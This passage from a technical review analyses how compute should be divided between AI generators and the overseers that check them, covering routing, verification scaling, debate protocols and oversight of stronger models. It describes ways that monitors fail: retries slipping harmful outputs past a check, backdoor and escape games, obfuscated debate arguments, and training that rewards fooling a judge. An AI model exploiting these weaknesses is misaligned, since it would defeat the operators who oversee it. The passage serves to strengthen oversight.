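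The screen's misses are harder to measure. Only about one in 19,000 of the outputs it passes is a violation, so a random audit of a few thousand would probably find none. Testing the screen on planted violations is more practical.

Whether a further check is worth its compute depends on how likely the output is to be bad when the operator runs the check. Suppose a miss does harm equivalent to 10,000 units of compute and a false alarm does harm equivalent to 100. Passing an unscreened output then has an expected loss of 10 units, so a 50-unit check would use more than it could save. Once the screen has flagged the output, the expected loss is 187 units for passing it and 98 for flagging it without a further check. Following the check's verdict reduces the expected loss to 10 units, or 60 including the compute for the check. At a correlation of 0.2 the total is 67, still less than 98. If the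 screen has passed the output, letting it through has an expected loss of only half a unit.

### Learning which cases to check further

The same reasoning extends to any number of cases and kinds of check. For each case, the operator chooses the option with the highest value of

expected benefit − λ × cost,

where λ now stands for the price of compute. Raising λ makes the operator more selective, so the operator can adjust it until the average cost matches the budget. The difficulty is that nobody knows the benefit of a check before running it. A router is a small model that predicts it from features of the case.

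*Reasoning Is Not Free* presents a router that decides whether a judge should reason before choosing the better of two responses. The researchers ran judges in both modes on 40,000 training pairs, and recorded whether each verdict was right and how many tokens it took. The router learned to maximise accuracy within an average budget, and the researchers then tested it on three other benchmarks. For a pair of judges based on Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

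| Policy | Accuracy | Cost relative to no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Never reason | 67.3% | 1.00 |
| Reason on randomly chosen cases | 73.0% | 2.44 |
| Reason where the router predicts a benefit | 80.4% | 2.45 |
| Always reason | 79.9% | 4.12 |

The router was 7 points more accurate than random choice with almost the same compute. It was as accurate as the judge that always reasoned but used only 60% as much compute, which is possible because reasoning makes some verdicts worse. Its advantage over other trained routers was smaller, at 0.6 to 1.1 points for three Qwen judges, and in two of those comparisons it used more compute than the closest of them.

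Asking the judge whether it needed to reason didn't work. Three Qwen models answered yes more than 99% of the time, so they used about as much compute as if they had always reasoned.

A router can also fail when the cases change. If new cases need longer reasoning than the training cases did, a router that stayed within its compute budget in training may exceed it in use. To guard against this, *Reasoning Is Not Free* gives extra weight in training to the cases that use the most compute and to those with the most errors. When the researchers trained a router on safety questions and tested it on material that took more reasoning, the version with extra weight on compute-heavy cases stayed within budget but was less accurate than one without it. An operator may accept that loss only if the budget must never be exceeded.

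*BudgetVerify* (Jenq and Shen, 2026) uses a router to choose among three levels of checking for answers to questions about company accounts. The router can accept the answer as it stands or order a light check that corrects only obvious slips, such as a figure copied from the wrong year. The third level uses the most compute. It solves the problem again without seeing the answer, does the arithmetic with a calculator, and compares the results. Jenq and Shen ran all three levels on 6,251 training questions and labelled each question with the level that gave the best value at a given λ. The router then learned to predict that label from the question, the size of the financial table and the proposed answer.

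Across six models from OpenAI and the Qwen family, this routing gave better accuracy for the compute it used than applying any one level of checking throughout. In some settings it matched or beat always solving the problem again, possibly because solving again sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one. Accuracy rose quickly with the first increases in compute and then levelled off. Every model also gave some wrong answers that no level of checking corrected.

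Those uncorrectable answers are a reason to route cases by how much a further check is expected to improve the answer, rather than by difficulty. A router that sent the hardest cases to the check that uses the most compute would use much of its compute on errors that the check can't fix, just as an overseer with a constant boundary spends a long time on cases that it can't settle. If such cases could do serious harm, the operator should send them to a different kind of overseer instead of having the same one check them for longer.

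Routing by features of the answer carries a further risk when the purpose is to catch misconduct, because a misbehaving system could learn to produce whatever features lead to the lightest check. BudgetVerify's features, for example, include the answering model's stated confidence and whether it lists its sources. An operator can reduce the risk by giving more weight to features that the overseen system doesn't write, such as the type of task and the permissions it involves.

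## Dividing compute between the overseer and the system it oversees

Stopping rules and routers divide an overseer's compute among cases. When the overseen system can attempt a task more than once, an operator must also choose between checking an attempt further and paying for another one. If one check takes c times as much compute as one candidate answer, N candidates with M checks each take

total compute = N × (1 + cM),

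in units of one candidate.

### How the overseer's errors limit the value of more candidates

Suppose the overseer passes or rejects each candidate, and the system returns one of the passing candidates at random, or nothing if none pass. Iyengar derived an exact formula for the probability that the system returns a correct answer. With b, m and a again standing for the base rate, the miss rate and the false alarm rate, it uses two quantities:

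- G = (1 − b)(1 − a), the chance that a candidate is correct and passes.
- P = G + b × m, the chance that a candidate passes, whether or not it is correct.

The overseer rejects all N candidates with probability (1 − P)^N, so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − P)^N. The one the system returns is correct with probability G/P, the share of passing candidates that are correct. Because candidates are independent, this share doesn't depend on how many others passed. Multiplying the two probabilities gives

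success = (G/P) × (1 − (1 − P)^N).

As N grows, coverage approaches 100%, but success approaches only G/P.

For example, suppose 30% of candidates are correct and the check has a false alarm rate of 10%. If its miss rate is 20%, G is 0.27 and P is 0.41, so the ceiling, G/P, is 65.9%. Reducing the miss rate to 10% lowers P to 0.34 and raises the ceiling to 79.4%.

| Candidates | Coverage | Success with a 20% miss rate | Success with a 10% miss rate |
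|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 27.0% | 27.0% |
| 2 | 51.0% | 42.9% | 44.8% |
| 4 | 76.0% | 57.9% | 64.3% |
| 8 | 94.2% | 64.9% | 76.6% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 65.8% | 79.3% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 65.9% | 79.4% |

With two candidates, adding a third raises success by 9 percentage points and switching to the better check raises it by 2. With four candidates, a fifth adds 3 points and the better check adds 6. With eight, a ninth adds less than half a point and the better check adds 12.

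However, a better check usually takes more compute. Suppose generating a candidate takes 1 unit of compute, the weaker check takes 0.5 units, and the better check takes 2. Generating and checking each candidate then takes 1.5 units with the weaker check and 3 with the better one.

| Budget | Weaker check | Better check |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 candidates, 57.9% | 2 candidates, 44.8% |
| 12 | 8 candidates, 64.9% | 4 candidates, 64.3% |
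| 24 | 16 candidates, 65.8% | 8 candidates, 76.6% |
| 48 | 32 candidates, 65.9% | 16 candidates, 79.3% |

At small budgets, the weaker check does better because it leaves enough compute for twice as many candidates. By 24 units, the weaker check has almost reached its ceiling, and the stronger check is 11 points ahead.

These tables assume that all tasks are equally hard, which can cause large errors. In Iyengar's example, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves a competition mathematics problem 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. Actual coverage is 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Iyengar therefore averages the formula over tasks of different difficulty.

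How much a better check helps also depends on how difficulty varies across tasks. Suppose the generator is right 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average is still 30%, but the ceilings fall to 43.5% with the weaker check and 46.6% with the better one. The better check now adds 3 points instead of 13.5, because no check can help on tasks where the generator never produces a correct answer.

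### Majority voting and written checks at equal compute

An operator can also select an answer without an overseer, by majority vote among many solutions. *When To Solve, When To Verify* compares this voting with written checks at equal compute. In the main experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 256 solutions to each of 128 competition problems, and a version of that model trained to check solutions wrote up to 32 checks of each one. The system returned the solution with the highest average score. A check could be twice as long as a solution, so one solution with 32 checks took as much compute as 65 unchecked solutions.

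When the researchers counted only the number of solutions, checking looked efficient because it matched voting with a quarter as many. Once they included the compute used for checking, voting did better at small budgets, and checking needed eight times as much compute to match it. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Checking eventually beat voting's best result by 3.8%, using 128 times as much compute. Other models and tests showed the same pattern with different multiples.

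| Generator and test | Compute that checking needed to match voting | Gain over voting | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16 times | Almost double | 256 times |

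Some of these gains are tiny, since 1.7% of 128 problems is about two problems. Checking helped most on hard problems, with a relative gain of up to 30% on the hardest level of MATH. The multiples depend heavily on the verifier. The trained verifier needed up to 16 times less compute than the same model only prompted to check the work, so with a better verifier, checking could be the better use of compute at much smaller budgets.

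The researchers then found the best split at each budget and fitted a power law to the results. The best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39, where C is total compute. With 100 times the compute, it is therefore best to generate about 14 times as many solutions and run 6 times as many checks on each. For Qwen-2.5-7B the exponents were 0.75 and 0.32, or 32 times the solutions and 4 times the checks per solution. For Llama-3.3-70B they were 0.69 and 0.43, or 24 and 7 times. In all three cases, the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks per solution.

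The two exponents come from separate fits, so the allocations they give may not add up to the whole budget. Suppose an operator starts with 16 solutions and 4 checks of each, and a check takes twice as much compute as a solution. If generating one solution takes one unit of compute, the total is 144 units. With a hundredfold budget, the first model's exponents give 221 solutions and 24 checks of each, which uses only three quarters of the compute. The operator should take the number of solutions from the fit and use the remaining compute for checks, which here allows 32 per solution.

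### Adding a cheap score to the vote

Almost all the extra compute in these comparisons goes to writing out the checks. Montgomery and colleagues compared verifiers that return only a score (discriminative verifiers) with ones that write out their reasoning (generative verifiers). Their discriminative verifier added only 2% to the compute for generating solutions, but on its own it was less accurate than voting. On AIME 2025 problems, the solution it picked from 32 candidates was right 60.8% of the time, compared with 66.6% for voting.

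The scores became useful when the researchers combined them with the votes. Weighted voting adds up the scores of all the solutions that reach the same answer, and the answer with the highest total wins. Pessimistic verification averages the scores for each answer and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

value of an answer = average score − 0.5 × ln N / (n + 1),

where n is the number of solutions that reach it. Suppose five solutions give answer A with scores of 0.4, three give B with scores of 0.8, and one gives C with a score of 0.95. Plain voting picks A and the highest score picks C. Weighted voting picks B, with a total of 2.4 against 2.0 for A and 0.95 for C. Pessimistic verification also picks B, at 0.53 against 0.22 and 0.40.

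On AIME 2025, weighted voting was right 68.8% of the time and pessimistic verification 69.1%. Across four tests, pessimistic verification beat plain voting by 0.8 to 2.5 points, a good improvement for 2% more compute.

Montgomery and colleagues also compared these combinations with Heimdall, the verifier that Shi and Jin trained to reason about competition problems. At equal compute on AIME 2025, votes combined with low-compute scores did better up to about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, enough to generate some 35 solutions. Beyond that, extra solutions added little and Heimdall's written checks did better. The difference in waiting time was even larger. On a single GPU, generating 32 solutions took 24 minutes, scoring them took 1.7 seconds, and having Heimdall check each one twice took 57 minutes.

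This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' finding that reasoning evaluators did better with 8 candidates than score-only evaluators did with 64. Their score-only evaluators had to choose by score alone, a method that Montgomery and colleagues also found weak. The advantage Montgomery and colleagues found came from combining scores with votes, which requires answers that an operator can easily compare. Two correct programs or essays rarely match word for word, and when an agent proposes a single action, there are no other answers to compare it with.

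### Scaling up both candidates and checks

Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025), in *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, used much more compute. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote 200 solutions to each question, and the same model then checked each solution up to 50 times. If the highest-scoring solutions were nearly tied but gave different answers, the model compared them in pairs. The researchers repeated the test with the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash as the checker.

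| Questions answered correctly | Voting on 200 solutions | Voting on 1,000 solutions | 200 solutions, checks by Pro | 200 solutions, checks by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (15 questions) | 4 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 460 | 460 | 467 | 456 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 118 | 120 | 135 | 119 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 75 | 73 | 97 | 84 |

Five times as many votes made almost no difference, so more compute for voting would have been wasted. For example, on one AIME problem, 124 of 200 solutions gave the answer 1 and only one gave the correct answer, 601, so voting would choose the wrong answer however many solutions it used. The checks gave the correct solution an average score of 0.98, while the best-scoring wrong answer got 0.76.

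The checks by Pro took far more compute than the votes. Each check on AIME took about 13,000 tokens, so 10,000 checks came to 130 million tokens, or about 650 dollars per question. A preliminary round of ten checks per solution, to remove the clearly bad ones, would lower this to an estimated 200 dollars. Using Flash as the verifier lowers it further to 12 dollars, and the whole process then takes about as much compute as voting on 500 solutions. At that price, checking still beat voting on AIME and LiveBench Reasoning, but it was no better on LiveBench Math and slightly worse on MATH. The AIME result comes from one run on 15 questions.

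Accuracy rose most when Zhao and colleagues increased both the number of solutions and the number of checks. When they looked only at questions where at least one solution was right, the verifier picked a right one more often as the number of solutions grew, even though it had more chances to pick a wrong one. They call this implicit scaling. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution with a clear argument, which is easier to recognise.

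In the earlier pass-or-reject example, by contrast, larger pools make selection less reliable. With the weaker check, the chance of returning a correct answer when the pool contains one falls from 90% with one candidate to 66% with sixteen. The results differ because one outstanding correct solution helps a system that picks the highest score, but not one that picks at random among passing candidates. Zhao and colleagues also left out questions already answered correctly by voting, so implicit scaling might be weaker across all questions.

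Verification during training may also become more valuable as compute budgets grow. *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal* (Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues, 2025) compares methods that learn from a verifier's scores with methods that only imitate expert solutions. It proves that the advantage of learning from a verifier grows with the square root of test-time compute as training data and compute increase together. This result is about how to train a model, so it doesn't determine how an operator should split compute between generating solutions and checking them.

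### How the ROC curve determines the ceiling

Dorner and colleagues used the ROC curve to prove that whether a larger pool of candidates keeps helping depends on the verifier's errors at its strictest thresholds. They count acceptance as positive, so their curve plots the share of correct candidates that pass against the miss rate, which is the share of incorrect candidates that pass. Strict thresholds that pass almost nothing are near the origin, and lenient ones that pass almost everything are near the top right corner.

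A system with a small budget can't afford to reject many candidates, so it uses the lenient end of the curve. A system with a large budget can reject nearly all of them and uses the strict end. Let p be the share of candidates that are correct and R the slope of the curve at the origin. R is how many times as often a correct candidate passes as a faulty one when the threshold is extremely strict. Then

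accuracy ceiling = p × R / (p × R + 1 − p).

When 30% of candidates are correct, an R of 9 gives a ceiling of 79.4%, the same ceiling as the better check in the example. A ceiling of 95% requires an R of 44.

The formula applies both to best-of-N, where the system returns the highest-scoring of N candidates, and to rejection sampling, where it generates candidates until one passes. The two methods differ at smaller budgets. Dorner and colleagues proved that if the ROC curve is concave, meaning it never gets steeper from left to right, rejection sampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N for the same average compute.

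Suppose the verifier is perfect and 30% of candidates are correct. The best of two candidates is then right 51% of the time. Rejection sampling can also average two attempts by rejecting half of all candidates, every one of them wrong. The accepted half includes all the correct candidates (30% of the total) and some wrong ones (20%), so the returned answer is right 60% of the time. Rejection sampling does better because it tries again only after a rejection, while best-of-two makes a second attempt even when the first is right. The drawbacks of rejection sampling are that the attempts have to run one after another and that the operator can't fix the compute for each task in advance.

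The two ends of the curve are largely independent, so verifiers that match at small budgets can differ greatly at large ones. Even if the curve is concave, accuracy that is still rising at one budget may rise no further or may eventually reach 100%. In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on GSM8K, verifiers with 4 billion and 32 billion parameters performed the same at small budgets, but a gap opened at larger ones. An operator who ran only a small pilot would have seen no reason to choose the larger verifier.

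According to *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025), the generator's coverage and the verifier's ROC curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

### A planner compared with fixed rules

The best split depends on the generator, the verifier, the task and the compute budget. Iyengar built a planner called SPLIT that uses a labelled pilot to choose the split. The planner estimates how difficulty and the verifier's error rates vary between tasks, and how strongly repeated checks of the same candidate agree. It then uses the success formula to predict the result of every split within the budget, and picks the best.

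Iyengar tested it with real language-model judges on tasks outside the pilot. The next table gives the average loss, in percentage points, compared with the best split in hindsight. Each judge call counted as much as one candidate.

| Rule | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Planner that assumes independent checks | 0.23 | 0.53 |
| Power law from *When To Solve, When To Verify* | 0.05 | 1.20 |
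| Always one check per candidate | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine checks per candidate | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Always using one check was nearly ideal on MATH-500, where repeated judge calls hardly help, but it lost 2.6 points on GPQA, where repeated calls do help. The power law came from a different setting, in which one generator checked its own work, so this is a test of how well the law transfers.

In another test on MATH, the power law and the rule "always use the strongest model" each lost about 12 points, while the planner lost 0.5. This exaggerates the planner's advantage, because at small budgets those two rules selected a 70-billion-parameter model that exceeded the budget, so they returned nothing. Most operators would have used a smaller model.

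In the same MATH test, the planner chose well even though its largest forecast error averaged 11 points. Most of that error was common to all the splits, so it barely affected their ranking.

Which verifier works better also depends on the task. A score that combined many weak verifiers selected a correct answer on 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it did so on only about 43% of problems, worse than a single judge call.

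Iyengar's test on software repairs is the clearest case of a check that lowers success. An agent attempted 492 real programming issues, and a language model estimated the probability that each repair was correct. With one attempt per issue, submitting every repair solved 32.5% of the issues, while submitting only those rated at least 50% likely to be correct solved 25.1%. The filter rejected about 23% of the correct repairs, and there was no second attempt to submit instead.

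By this measure, a filter can never help with only one attempt, because a withheld repair and a wrong one both count as failures. The planner used no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two and a stricter one for four or more. With at least two attempts, choosing the highest-scoring repair beat every fixed threshold.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) argues that any fixed policy uses too much compute on easy prompts or searches too little on hard ones. Iyengar simulated a planner that stopped work on a programming problem once a candidate passed and gave the remaining compute to unsolved ones. Its solve rate was on average 0.56 points higher than the fixed plan's. The gain was small partly because no generator could solve most of the problems.

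### A procedure for choosing the split

An operator can apply these results in five steps:

1. Collect tasks that resemble those the system will face. Have the generator write many candidates for each one, and label them as correct or faulty. Iyengar mostly used 32 per task.
2. Have the overseer judge each candidate several times. Estimate the miss rate, the false alarm rate and the correlation between repeated verdicts, with separate correlations for correct and faulty candidates.
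3. List the splits that fit the budget. Include one with no checks and, where answers are comparable, one with plain voting and one with votes weighted by a cheap score.
4. Calculate the success of each split for each task and average the results. Choose the best split on half of the tasks and measure it on the other half.
5. Repeat the pilot whenever the generator or the overseer changes. A stronger generator, for example, may make mistakes that are harder to catch.

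The correlation can determine which split works better. In the earlier example, 30% of candidates are correct, and the overseer has a false alarm rate of 10% and a miss rate of 20%. If a check takes as much compute as a candidate, a budget of 24 covers either 12 candidates with one check each or 6 candidates with three checks each, with the overseer following the majority verdict.

| Split | Success if checks are independent | Success if their correlation is 0.5 |
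|---|---|---|
| 12 candidates, one check each | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| 6 candidates, three checks each | 74.7% | 64.9% |

Independent checks would cut the miss rate from 20% to 10.4%. If the checks have a correlation of 0.5, the beta-binomial model gives a miss rate of 18.4%, which is too small an improvement to make up for having half as many candidates. An operator who assumed the checks were independent would lose almost one point instead of gaining the expected 9.

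Keeping each task's results separate also matters, because judges tend to make different errors on easy and hard tasks. Using nine judge calls on GPQA produced a gain of 4.8 points. The predicted gain was 10.0 points using error rates averaged over all tasks, and 4.6 points using each pilot task's own rates.

The pilot should also include at least one split with as many candidates as the operator might use, since the ceiling can't be measured with small pools. An operator who can't run a split that large should treat any forecast for larger pools as a guess.

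### When the aim is to catch harmful outputs

All of these comparisons count only correct answers, so a wrong answer scores the same as no answer. This is reasonable for a mathematics test, but not when a wrong answer could do harm. With the weaker check in the example, going from 1 to 16 candidates raises the share of tasks answered correctly from 27% to 66%, but it also raises the share answered wrongly from 14% to 34%.

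To take harm into account, let h be the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a correct one. The operator then wants the highest value of

share of tasks with a correct answer − h × share of tasks with a wrong answer.

With the weaker check, this value is negative whenever h is above 1.9, and each extra candidate lowers it further, so the system should return nothing. The better check raises the limit to 3.9. For a seriously harmful output, h could be in the thousands, and generating more candidates would be a mistake unless the miss rate were extremely low.

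The software filter may look better by this standard. If it had passed half of the faulty repairs, it would have withheld about 7 correct repairs and 34 faulty ones for every 100 issues. An operator who mainly wanted to keep faulty code out of a product might accept that, even though the filter lowered the benchmark score.

Repeated attempts can also defeat a good overseer. Suppose every answer the system writes to a certain request is harmful, the overseer has an independent 99% chance of catching each one, and the system retries until an answer passes. A harmful answer gets through 1% of the time if the system is allowed one attempt, 15% if it is allowed 16, and 47% if it is allowed 64. An operator should therefore limit retries after a flag for harm and send repeated flags to a person.

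Extra candidates add little when harmful outputs are rare. If 99.9% of outputs are sound, coverage is already 99.9% with a single candidate. The power laws that favour more solutions come from tasks where the generator often fails, so they don't apply here. Using the compute for more or better checks is more likely to help.

The overseer's threshold for accepting an output also matters. An overseer that screens ordinary traffic has to pass nearly all sound outputs, so it works at the lenient end of Dorner and colleagues' curve, while selection from a large pool depends on the strict end. An operator who does both needs to measure the detection rate at a false alarm rate acceptable for screening, and may need a different overseer for each task.

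## Setting the budget when the overseen system grows stronger

An operator who has chosen a deliberation budget for overseeing one model will eventually have to oversee a stronger one. The stronger model will probably make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones may be more convincing. In the drift-diffusion model, a more convincing mistake means a lower drift rate. The time needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the inverse square of the drift rate, so a 30% fall in drift rate would roughly double the budget.

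The rule assumes that every case has the same drift. If drift varies between cases, a lower average also makes drift negative in more of them, and in those cases deliberation favours the wrong verdict. The next table shows the budget that keeps accuracy at 92.1% as the average drift μ falls. In the last column, drift has a standard deviation η of 0.25 times the noise s, as in the earlier examples.

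| Average drift (μ/s) | Budget if every case has this drift | Budget if drift varies (η/s = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 8.0 | 16 |
| 0.45 | 9.9 | 26 |
| 0.40 | 12.5 | 57 |
| 0.35 | 16.3 | No budget is enough |

In the last row, accuracy with varying drift approaches 91.9% but never reaches the target. The required budget rises slowly at first and then without limit, so an operator can't safely extrapolate it from earlier upgrades.

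### Errors from stronger models

The most detailed measurements come from *Variation in Verification*. Zhou and colleagues had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then had each model check answers from all 15. They compared detection rates only on questions that every generator had got wrong at least once, to separate the generator's strength from the difficulty of the question.

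Errors from stronger generators were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B detected 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by Qwen3-32B. In Zhou and colleagues' examples, weak generators contradicted themselves, while strong ones reasoned consistently from an early mistake, such as missing a case.

On harder questions, by contrast, verifiers rejected more right answers, but the rate at which they caught wrong answers showed no clear trend. One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare results. Their own answer is more often wrong on a hard problem, so they reject more right ones.

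Using a stronger verifier helped most on questions of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65%, even for verifiers that were much better at solving problems. Zhou and colleagues also tested two verifiers that reason at length, and these verifiers' detection rates still fell as the generators improved.

Mistakes in the answer key may exaggerate the fall, because a verifier that rightly passes a correct answer is counted as missing an error if the key marks that answer wrong. If 1% of the key is wrong, those questions account for 20% of the apparent errors of a model that is marked wrong 5% of the time, but only 2.5% for a model marked wrong 40% of the time.

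Part of the fall in detection may also come from a looser threshold, because verifiers passed more of the right answers from stronger generators too. Suppose a verifier passes 95% of right answers from both generators. The drop in detection from 68% to 17% then lowers d′ from 2.1 to 0.7, and with constant drift the verifier would need about nine times the budget to make up the difference. If it instead passes 90% of the weaker generator's right answers and 98% of the stronger one's, d′ falls only from 1.7 to 1.1, and two and a half times the budget with a stricter threshold would be enough.

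Iyengar found direct evidence of such a shift in 19 reward models that scored answers to competition mathematics problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 passed wrong answers from Llama-3.1-70B more often than those from Llama-3.1-8B. When the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 of the 19 passed the stronger generator's errors more often, which is what chance would produce. This comparison covers only two generators and one test, but it suggests that an operator should retune the threshold before adding more deliberation.

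An operator can't retune a fixed set of code tests in this way. Iyengar repeated an analysis by Benedikt Stroebl and colleagues, comparing how programs by 17 models did on the original tests of HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and on a much larger set of tests. The share of faulty programs that passed the original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The models ranked almost the same by this miss rate as by ability.

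The miss rate can rise without more faults getting through. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty programs in 1,000, and the tests catch 90 of them. A better model avoids 80 of those 90 faults but still makes the 10 that the tests can't catch. The miss rate rises from 10% to 50%, although 10 faulty programs pass in both cases. More faults get through only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the base rate shrinks. In the example from Zhou and colleagues, the miss rate rose from 32% to 83%, a factor of 2.6, so fewer errors would pass if the stronger generator made less than 38% as many errors as the weaker one.

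The operator needs to know the overseer's miss rate on the errors the new model actually makes. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) points out that a verifier can be excellent on random errors and still miss many of the errors its generator tends to make. Testing an overseer on planted faults or another model's mistakes may therefore make it look better than it is.

### Why the judge's work might stay small

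Oversight could continue to need little compute if checking is much easier than solving. For example, anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors, even if finding them took a long search. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), five models solved 60% to 74% of a set of coding or logic problems and judged proposed answers correctly 76% to 91% of the time. This comparison overstates how much easier checking is, because random guessing gets half of yes-or-no verdicts right.

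Debate is a proposal for keeping the judge's work small on tasks that are too long to check directly. Two AI systems argue opposite sides, and a person or a weaker model decides between them. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, analysed how much work this leaves for the judge. Their simplest protocol for long tasks has three steps:

1. Debater A writes out every step of the work.
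2. Debater B names one step as wrong.
3. The judge examines only that step. B wins if it is wrong, and A wins if it is right.

B can win by pointing to a mistake in A's work, but every challenge fails if the work has none. The number of human judgements therefore stays constant however long the work is, while the debaters' computing time grows slightly faster than the work's length. Debate moves the job of checking everything from the judge to the opposing debater.

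People don't always agree about a step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol. In their example, A reviews research on caffeine and learning and leaves out a study because its methods are flawed. A must also estimate how likely a person is to agree with leaving it out, say 75%. If B challenges the estimate, people vote on that question alone, and A wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

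The number of judgements now grows with K², where K measures how sensitive the final answer is to people's judgements. K is 3 if changing the probability of each judgement by up to 1 percentage point could change the probability of the final answer by up to 3 points. A fragile argument can have a K as large as its number of steps, and debate then saves nothing. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs about 20 million samples of human judgement to settle one challenge. Constants in such proofs are often far larger than necessary, so the theorem is useful for estimating how the number of judgements grows, but not for setting a budget.

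A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), proved that the number of bits of the debate that the judge has to read grows at most with the logarithm of the problem's size, for every problem that debate can efficiently decide. If a circuit with a million logic gates can compute the answer, the judge needs to read at most 23 bits.

All these guarantees depend on strong assumptions. The 2023 theorems require an argument that people could check in full given enough time, and debaters that can predict human judgements accurately. They also assume that human judgement on a single step is correct by definition, or correct on average. The 2023 paper leaves open what happens when the judge is wrong about some kinds of step.

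It also leaves open the problem of obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater may split a claim into many parts, one of which is wrong, in a way that stops either debater from finding the wrong part. The opponent can then detect that there is an error but has no specific part to challenge. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the opponent instead gives a probability for each part, so it doesn't have to find the mistake.

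### Success rates when the overseer is weaker

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how oversight depends on capability by having language models play four games. In each game, a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers talk and vote to find the one hidden Mafia member | 13.5% |
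| Debate | A judge picks the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An auditor looks for a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

The gap is in points on Elo, a rating system from chess in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. Engels and colleagues took general ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' responses, and fitted how skill at each game changes with a model's general rating.

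The success rates are extrapolations for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every stage has to succeed, so three stages with an 80% chance each would all succeed only 51% of the time. The 51.7% rate for debate is almost no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. Success generally falls as the gap between the overseer and the overseen system widens.

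The games also differ in who gains from greater capability. In Debate, more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, attackers gained more than auditors because stronger attackers more often wrote backdoors that worked. Working backdoors written by stronger models escaped detection as often as those written by weaker ones.

These low figures don't contradict the debate theorems, because in three of the games the Guard has no critic as strong as the Houdini, and in Debate the judge can misjudge the arguments. Engels and colleagues used simple games and told the models to deceive. They varied the models but not the Guard's compute, so we can't tell from their results how much of a capability gap a larger budget would close.

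Elasky and colleagues tested whether a strong critic helps a weaker judge by comparing judges who read a critique with judges who read only what the answering model wrote. In three of five pairings of models, the critique lowered the judge's miss rate by 7.3 to 10.0 points, with little change in false alarms. Further rounds of argument added nothing, so an operator could use just one critique.

In the other two pairings, the critique didn't help. The critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judges did less checking of their own. Without a critic, one of these judges, a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, had worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts. That share fell to between 16% and 31% when it had a critic.

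The judge's own weaknesses also matter. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) found that reading a debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% on questions about unfamiliar technology. Results for model judges were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), 121 of 196 judges sided with the debater whose arguments exploited a cognitive bias. Of the eight judges who looked for inconsistencies, only two sided with that debater.

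Another option is to give the overseer a smaller question. *FormalJudge* (2026) used four Qwen models, with 7 to 72 billion parameters, as both judges and agents, and tested all 16 pairings. The agents' records contained deception. Ordinary judges became less accurate as the agents grew, and reasoning before the verdict didn't consistently help. The researchers then had the judge extract only individual facts, which a logic program combined into a verdict. With this method, the smallest judge was more accurate on the largest agent than any ordinary judge.

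### When training rewards passing the check

So far, most of the errors have been mistakes the generator made while trying to answer correctly. This changes when a developer uses the overseer's verdicts as a reward in training, because training then makes any output the overseer approves more common, whether or not it is correct.

Suppose an overseer catches every fault except those of one kind, which make up 2% of ordinary faults. If training the overseen system raises that kind to half of all faults, the detection rate drops from 98% to 50%, although the overseer hasn't changed. More verdicts won't help, because the overseer repeats the same mistake. *Odds Law* (2026) therefore distinguishes the average miss rate from the worst case, which is the highest pass rate a generator could achieve by choosing which wrong answers to give. The worst case is low for a sound proof checker but often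 not for a learned judge.

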